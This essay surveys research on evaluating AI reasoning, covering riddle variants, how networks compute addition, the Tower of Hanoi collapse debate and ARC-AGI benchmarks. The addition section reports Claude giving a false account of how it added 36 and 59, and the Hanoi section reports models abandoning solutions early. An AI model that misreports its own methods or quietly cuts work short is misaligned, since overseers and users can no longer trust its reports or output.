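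Much stronger models still have trouble when a familiar problem is changed so that it no longer contains a trick. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon who is not a boy's father says "I can't operate, he's my son", and the solver has to realise that the surgeon is his mother. If the text says outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, there is nothing to work out. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles and on altered versions without a trick. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, got 98.8% of the original riddles right and 30.1% of the altered ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on the originals (81.3%) but much better on the altered versions (61.6%).

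Opus looked for an inventive solution in 77.8% of the trials that didn't need one, and Haiku in 37.3%. Opus can almost certainly understand the plain version of such a question, so the familiar riddle is probably interfering. An evaluator could check this by warning the model that some items contain no trick, if the people in the comparison get the same warning.

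## Addition: does a non-human method count?

Addition is a good case for deciding whether a machine can have an ability if it gets its right answers in an unfamiliar way. Nobody disputes the right answers, and people have a standard method for finding them. Researchers mostly have to guess how a language model answers a riddle, but they have worked out much of how several neural networks add. The methods they found are generally not the one children learn at school.

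A memorised table can't explain general success at adding large numbers. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A machine trained on a quadrillion (10¹⁵) of those sums would have seen about one in 80,000. If it also got nearly all the others right, it couldn't be looking them up, just as no real machine could hold Block's table of conversations.

With small numbers, though, a language model could memorise the answers. The numbers below 100 form only 10,000 pairs, and a model with billions of adjustable values has ample room to store their sums. Most of the sums that researchers have traced through networks are about this small. A high score on them doesn't rule out memorisation, so the researchers had to examine how the networks produced their answers.

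### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, as it would if it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, which it could not have achieved by looking up memorised training answers.

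By then the network was turning each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, and adding the hours means adding the angles. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 + 5 on the ordinary clock, these give

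cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The only position with that cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a dial with 113 positions the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, which leaves little margin. The network therefore uses five dials. Going up by one number moves the hand by 14/113 of a turn on one dial, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on all five, while a wrong answer that scores well on one usually scores badly on another. If the dials count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the next number up totals about −2.

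Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, which correspond to the dials, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons, the small units that do much of the computing, with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

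*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned this "Clock" method and others learned a different one, which the researchers named "Pizza".

### Rough size and last digit

Large language models learn addition from text. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), the AI company Anthropic described how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers and gets something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

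The step from 6 and 9 to 5 comes from a small memorised table. People have memorised the same table and rely on it in the schoolbook method, instead of working out 6 + 9 afresh in every column. So finding a table inside a machine doesn't show that the table is all the machine has.

Anthropic's researchers found the same component active in text with no plus sign in it. One passage was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the year of publication. The volume number plus 1959 gives 1995, so here too last digits of 6 and 9 produce a 5. When the researchers suppressed this component and activated the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the component supplies the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

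They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them internally. Turing's oral examiner would probably have accepted the reply, but it was false. This counts against Claude's ability to report on itself, not its ability to add, and is a reason not to rely on such reports to establish what method it used.

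Anthropic says its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that the researchers trace the steps through a "replacement model", in which easier-to-interpret parts replace some of the original ones. A step in the resulting diagram might therefore exist only in the replacement model. Changing the last-digit component changed Claude's answer in the expected way, which is evidence that Claude uses that step too.

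### Dials or a bag of rules

Researchers disagree about how some smaller models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found dials again. The four dials go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the first separates odd numbers from even ones and the third tracks the last digit. Another value rises steadily with the size of the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, because it combines circles with a steady rise. A number's position on the helix is given by nine values: a sine and a cosine for each of the four dials, and one for size.

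The researchers' main test replaced GPT-J's internal values for one number with its values for another. Suppose GPT-J is given the sum 36 + 59, and the researchers save its values for 36. They then give it 12 + 59 and replace the values for 12 with the saved ones, which raises the score of the answer 95. Next they repeat the swap with values calculated from the helix formula. On average, at the most effective layer of the network, the saved values raised the score of the first sum's answer by 8.34, and the helix values raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A formula with as many terms but no periodic ones raised it by only 3.09.

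GPT-J appears to build a helix for the answer out of the helices for the two numbers, and then read the answer off it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that step. They also say the clock method may be only one of several the model uses. The helix formula did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not a complete account of how these models represent numbers.

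Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large number of simple rules that each favour certain answers, rather than a general algorithm or a store of answers. When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. Each rule adds a little support for the answers it favours, directly or through later neurons, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

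The researchers sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by the rules they follow, and 91% fitted at least one type of rule. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that rule applied, and generally by less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

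The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. One treats a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 as a rule, while the other treats it as reading a position on the dial that goes round every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating patterns are part of the mechanism, but not all of it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of its performance, so it may also use rules that don't fit the dials. Researchers still dispute whether all these parts amount to one method.

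Both teams also measured how often the models add correctly:

| Model | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Numbers from 0 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 8B (version 3.1, then 3) | 98.0% | 97% |

GPT-J and Pythia do far worse over the wider range, but the difference may be partly due to the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used the smaller numbers, added instructions because the bare sum gave much worse results, while Nikankin and colleagues gave the models only the sum. Larger numbers also seem to be harder in themselves. All three models in the first column had trouble with the larger numbers even below 100, and GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones.

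The errors don't come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They found that more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but that those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf would call it mechanistic chauvinism to deny that this is really addition on the grounds that nobody adds by turning dials. Someone who objects this way treats a non-human strategy as a narrow one, however well the model performs. Their slogan for this attitude is "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

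They judge competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are, and they use addition as an example. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums isn't competent, because it can't deal with a sum that isn't in the table. A model that has learned a general algorithm could be competent even if no person adds that way.

The clock network passes this test within its range. It solved thousands of sums it had never seen, though it needed only 30% of the answers to get the rest. But it has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112, so a complete table of 12,769 answers would do just as well on any question it could be given. It would not work for a 114-hour clock, because all its dials move in multiples of 1/113 of a turn. We therefore have to state the range over which we are calling a method general.

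The bag of heuristics is more general than the table but less general than the algorithm. The numbers from 0 to 300 form 90,601 ordered pairs, and Llama 3 8B adds 97% of them correctly using mainly about 3,200 neurons, too few for each to store the answer to just one sum. But a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with answers between 450 and 480, which need their own rules, whereas carrying works the same way in every column, however many there are.

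A method can be general in the tasks it's used for as well as in the numbers it handles. Claude uses its last-digit table in journal references as well as in sums. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reports something similar about Llama 3.1 8B in *A geometric calculator*. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It seems to use the same "addition module" for several tasks. A pocket calculator gets every sum that fits on its display right, but it can't recognise that a question about August calls for a sum. If generality across numbers and flexibility across tasks are both part of competence, the calculator does better than the language models on the first but worse on the second.

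### Sums that nobody has tested

A machine's method matters, whether or not it is a human one, partly because nobody can test the machine on 8 × 10¹⁹ sums. If it made no mistakes on 10,000 random ones, we could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.03%, but it could still get about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ of the full set wrong.

The errors might also be concentrated in cases that random tests rarely include. In 1,234,567,891 + 8,765,432,109, the first column produces a carry that runs through all the others, and the answer is exactly ten billion. Only about one in two billion random pairs of ten-digit numbers has such a carry. Anyone who understands carrying can see, without trying it, that the schoolbook method handles such a sum. We have no comparable argument for a bag of rules. Even a high score can be a poor guide to other cases. In the 2026 experiments with riddles, Claude Opus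 4.6 solved nearly all the originals but failed most of the versions without a trick.

Knowing a method can also help us predict where it will fail. When Claude adds two-digit numbers, the rough estimate only has to be within about five of the answer, because the last digit then determines which nearby number is correct. With ten-digit numbers the estimate would still have to be within about five, an error of less than one part in a billion, and no rough estimate is that precise. A model that adds such numbers without writing out the steps must therefore do something beyond the two paths Anthropic described, such as working on the other digits separately. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers can learn to do this, with parallel streams for different digits. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that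 read numbers one digit at a time.

Most people can't do ten-digit sums in their heads either, so a fair test would let the model write out its steps, as people do on paper. With that condition, Millière and Rathkopf can accept the objection, because it is about how general the method is. The objection treats the method as useful evidence about cases nobody has tried, without requiring it to be a human one.

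This evidence also has limits, because researchers can identify a circuit that contributes little to what the network does, and can read human ideas into it. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they sorted neurons into rule types that people can recognise. Even with a convincing circuit diagram, researchers therefore still need to test the model on longer and more unusual sums.

### People as the only undisputed example

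Millière and Rathkopf also consider a more basic objection, that human cognition may be the only proper standard for language models. People are the only indisputable example of thinking that works through language, and the models learn from what people produce.

They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they want to use these as a guide to what to look for, without requiring every human feature. Otherwise the definition alone can determine the answer. If adding required living neurons, no computer could add, and no experiment would be relevant. They think debates about a model's abilities should be about its algorithms, not what it is made of.

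This reply is convincing for addition. Under the rules of arithmetic, 36 + 59 is 95 whether or not anyone has ever carried a 1. The point about training data is also weaker than it seems, because Claude learned to describe carrying from human text but still adds in a different way.

The reply is harder to apply to some abilities that psychologists test. Whether a remark about the curtains is a faux pas depends on how people feel and what they expect of one another. A model could still work that out by a non-human method, but evaluators would need people's judgments to check its answer.

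## Tower of Hanoi: is a collapse on long puzzles proof of fake reasoning?

A method that works on short sums or small puzzles may fail on larger ones. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this to test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones with the same rules.

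### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers used puzzles partly because they suspected that models had seen many of the usual maths problems in training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while people did better. Puzzles also let the researchers raise the difficulty by adding pieces and check every move with a simulator.

In the Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

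In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers swap places along a line, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

Most of the experiments compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better, and on large ones both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

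Two further results seemed to show that the models weren't failing only because the puzzles were hard. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models collapsed, the models' reasoning became shorter, even though they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

The paper calls its puzzles a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but also says that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some readers took its blunter title as the main claim. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) summarises the puzzle paper as claiming that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" because they eventually fail as tasks get longer.

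### Three replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One complaint was that the models ran out of space, because they could write at most 64,000 tokens (word fragments). At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 12 discs takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, so a failure at 13 discs would prove nothing about a model's reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the sizes above 12. But eight discs need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen originally calculated that it could, by assuming that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, but corrected this after readers pointed out that they don't.

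The corrected version argues that models stop early of their own accord. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *Lost in Context* (2026) tested six models on up to 12 discs. It attributes 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to giving up early rather than to a lack of capability. Shojaee and colleagues studied these two reasoning models most closely, so giving up early may well explain why the models' reasoning got shorter. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounted for only 11% of failures.

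However, an answer that stops early is incomplete, and it doesn't show that the model could have finished. Many of the original failures were also wrong moves. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences.

Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team tested such cases and counted them as failures. The team later removed those cases. The remaining results still show the collapse, because it mostly began at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings.

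Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning. But if a model can write out the method, its failure to list the moves for 15 discs must have a cause other than not knowing the method.

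In the Apple team's own experiment, supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference, which also suggests that the trouble lies in carrying out the method. Their result for Checker Jumping is harder to interpret because the algorithm they supplied tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

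A method becomes harder to carry out without error as the number of steps grows, even if every step is equally easy. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the solution. The probability of a perfect run with N discs is then p^(2^N − 1).

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
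| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Because each extra disc doubles the number of moves, it roughly squares the probability of success. On a graph with discs along the bottom, this looks like a sudden collapse, but the model in the example reasons exactly as well with 15 discs as with five. (The ADeLe method of grading test items treats their length as a separate demand, called Volume.)

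Some of the Apple results fit this calculation well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, it should solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles. That means one success or none in about two dozen attempts, which is consistent with the collapse the researchers found at nine discs.

The formula above predicts an abrupt collapse on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that applies the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate. This undermines the common reading of such a collapse as a sign of pattern matching. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, though they had proposed that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while an abrupt collapse would indicate pattern matching. They tested newer models,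 including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, beyond a certain size.

### When nothing is left to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number assigned to it. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written-out reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake.

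The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The models, including larger ones, made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were not affected, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh.

Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small differences in skill can produce gaps this large. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693.

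Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, applied a similar idea to the Tower of Hanoi itself. They asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disc solution and gave them a rule for choosing which disc to move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disc. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. They also scrambled the discs' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

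They found that the assumption of independent errors fitted their results poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until one is large enough to change the output. This gives a formula with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors are likely. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, for illustration, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy were also 63% at 100 moves, it would fall much more gently, from 79% at 50 moves to 40% at 200. A good fit doesn't prove the explanation, since other causes might produce a similar curve. But the models in this experiment had very little to work out, so their collapse can't show that they were unable to find a solution.

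### What error accumulation doesn't explain

Shojaee and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers removed the randomness, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. This shows that randomness isn't the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it, including the accumulating kind Raju and Netrapalli describe.

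They were also surprised that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. Individual runs can differ that much by luck. At 99% accuracy per move, 39% of runs would go wrong within 50 moves and 37% would get past 100. A consistent difference between the averages would be stronger evidence that larger puzzles make each move less reliable.

The failure on River Crossing is much harder to explain by the puzzle's length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, with its first mistake as early as the fourth crossing. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves 90% of the time, so Claude must have been choosing crossings badly rather than making an occasional slip in a plan it knew.

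Lawsen argues that such differences arise because each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles because these are scarce on the web. If that is right, the models' skill depends on familiarity, which is closer to what the paper's title suggests. Researchers could compare how models perform on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles with equally long solutions and equally difficult searches to separate the two explanations.

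### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors ruin long solutions, correcting them should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, and called it separately for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next call.

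The harness repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p and the right answer has a single rival, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of any mistake in the whole solution is then about 0.1%, whereas a perfect run without voting would be practically impossible. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which wasn't entirely true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. The complete solution still contained no errors.

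### Whose ability is it?

The experiment shows that GPT-4.1-mini can choose the next move very reliably when it has the rule and the position. Voting couldn't have produced this ability, because it only helps if the model already gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. But the model didn't keep track of the whole task, and the harness caught its mistakes. The model and the harness therefore achieved the million-move solution together.

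It is also weak evidence of whether the model can find a strategy, since the researchers supplied one. They did so to separate what they call "insight" from execution, and they note that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. They also acknowledge that some important problems may not split into small steps, or that the split may be too hard to find.

Some of this help seems fair by human standards. A person solving a wooden Tower of Hanoi can see where the discs are after every move, and the harness gave the model the same information. Voting is more like having several people check each move. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with one another rather than with people, so their experiments don't show how many people could list 1,023 moves correctly without a board.

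Newer models still need help with some long tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on a different kind of problem, in which researchers could increase the number of dependent steps. At a depth of 127, each model solved 3 of 100 problems without tools. At 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. When the models could write and run code, both solved all ten of the shallow problems they were given. In a test where accuracy without tools was 1%, their accuracy with tools was 88% by a conservative count.

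Shojaee and colleagues would not count such a result as better reasoning. They compare tool use to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. This is a good reason to test models without tools, as long as the exam mainly tests understanding. But a teacher testing understanding wouldn't set a thousand integrals and fail any student who made a single slip.

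## ARC-AGI: puzzles chosen because people find them easy

A system can be good at a task because it is intelligent or because someone prepared it thoroughly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that measuring skill alone can't separate the two, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task. They can train it on enough examples or build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did when they encoded what chess books teach. Chollet therefore treats intelligence as the process that produces skill, and defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

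This efficiency depends on what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it practised. Suppose two people who have never played anything similar become equally good at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after five hundred. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the quick learner would score higher on Chollet's measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his definition, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence.

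The definition doesn't refer to people, but they matter when someone applies it, because a fair comparison has to account for differences in prior knowledge, and a language model has been trained on much of the web. Chollet's solution was a test that requires only knowledge nearly everyone has.

### Grids with a hidden rule

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. In an example from Mitchell's post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the rule is to cut out the part of the grid inside the largest rectangle.

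The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea that objects hold together and persist, a sense of small quantities, and simple spatial notions such as symmetry and containment. Adults clearly have this knowledge, though psychologists dispute whether people are born with it. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised solution to one doesn't solve another. Chollet published 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and kept the rest for testing.

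Machines did badly at first. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. In December 2024 a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a different hidden set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 a puzzle. That cost matters if intelligence is efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

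ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, verifies the official scores by running the models itself on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. It doesn't publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to the AI companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep the data.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but had fewer puzzles that a nearly trivial method could solve, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). ARC Prize tested the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from the same month, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90% on both.

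ARC Prize suspects that some of this skill came from training data after all. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize found one clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, but Gemini wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's standard colour code.

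### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, asked models for the rule as well as the grid to find out how they were solving such puzzles. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

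In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person wrote exactly that. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but depends on which number stands for which colour. Renumbering the colours could change Claude's answer without changing the puzzle in any way that matters to a person.

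Given the grids as numbers and access to code, o3 answered 75.6% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 19% of Claude's. For people the figure was about 7%, though it could be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so they couldn't use number shortcuts, and nobody has tested whether they would if they could.

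When the models received pictures, they often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 got only 29.2% of the answers right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini scored 5.8% on answers and 23.5% on rules. Accuracy alone would therefore underestimate the models' grasp of the concepts in this format and overestimate it in the other.

This assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Over 90% of the grids the researchers checked matched the stated rule, whether the grid was right or wrong. A match doesn't prove that the model used the rule, since Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 also matched its answer. A match is more convincing when the stated rule is peculiar and the grid contains the mistake that rule would produce.

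Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules incorrect. A handful of examples always fits more than one rule, and the answer key follows the rule people find natural. The right answer to an ARC puzzle therefore depends partly on how people generalise, unlike the answer to a sum. A machine could learn quickly and still fail because it generalises differently from people.

Even the human score on these puzzles is uncertain. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues report a different human score, probably in part because they counted only first attempts.

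### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

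ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it is true of people as a group but not of the typical person. A game that only one person in five can finish would still qualify about 62% of the time. Many of the games, however, had six or more solvers.

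Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level the score is

(h / a)²

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took, with a cap slightly above 100%. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model that finishes only three levels of a five-level game can't score above 40%. Thinking between actions is free.

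The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revised paper uses roughly the median of those who finished the level. If the second-best player took 40 actions, the median finisher took 60 and a model took 80, the model would score 25% against the original baseline and 56% against the revised one.

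ARC Prize verified all these scores on its 55 semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

(The March figure comes from the revised paper. At launch, the best reported score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.)

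ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre but doesn't establish what data Anthropic used.

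### Two scores for the same model

The two Astra scores differ mainly because of what the harness let the model keep from one move to the next. Originally, the official leaderboard allowed no special harness. Every model got the same short prompt, and its visible reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence and exclude any intelligence people had built into a harness. It also had evidence that hand-built strategies don't transfer. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

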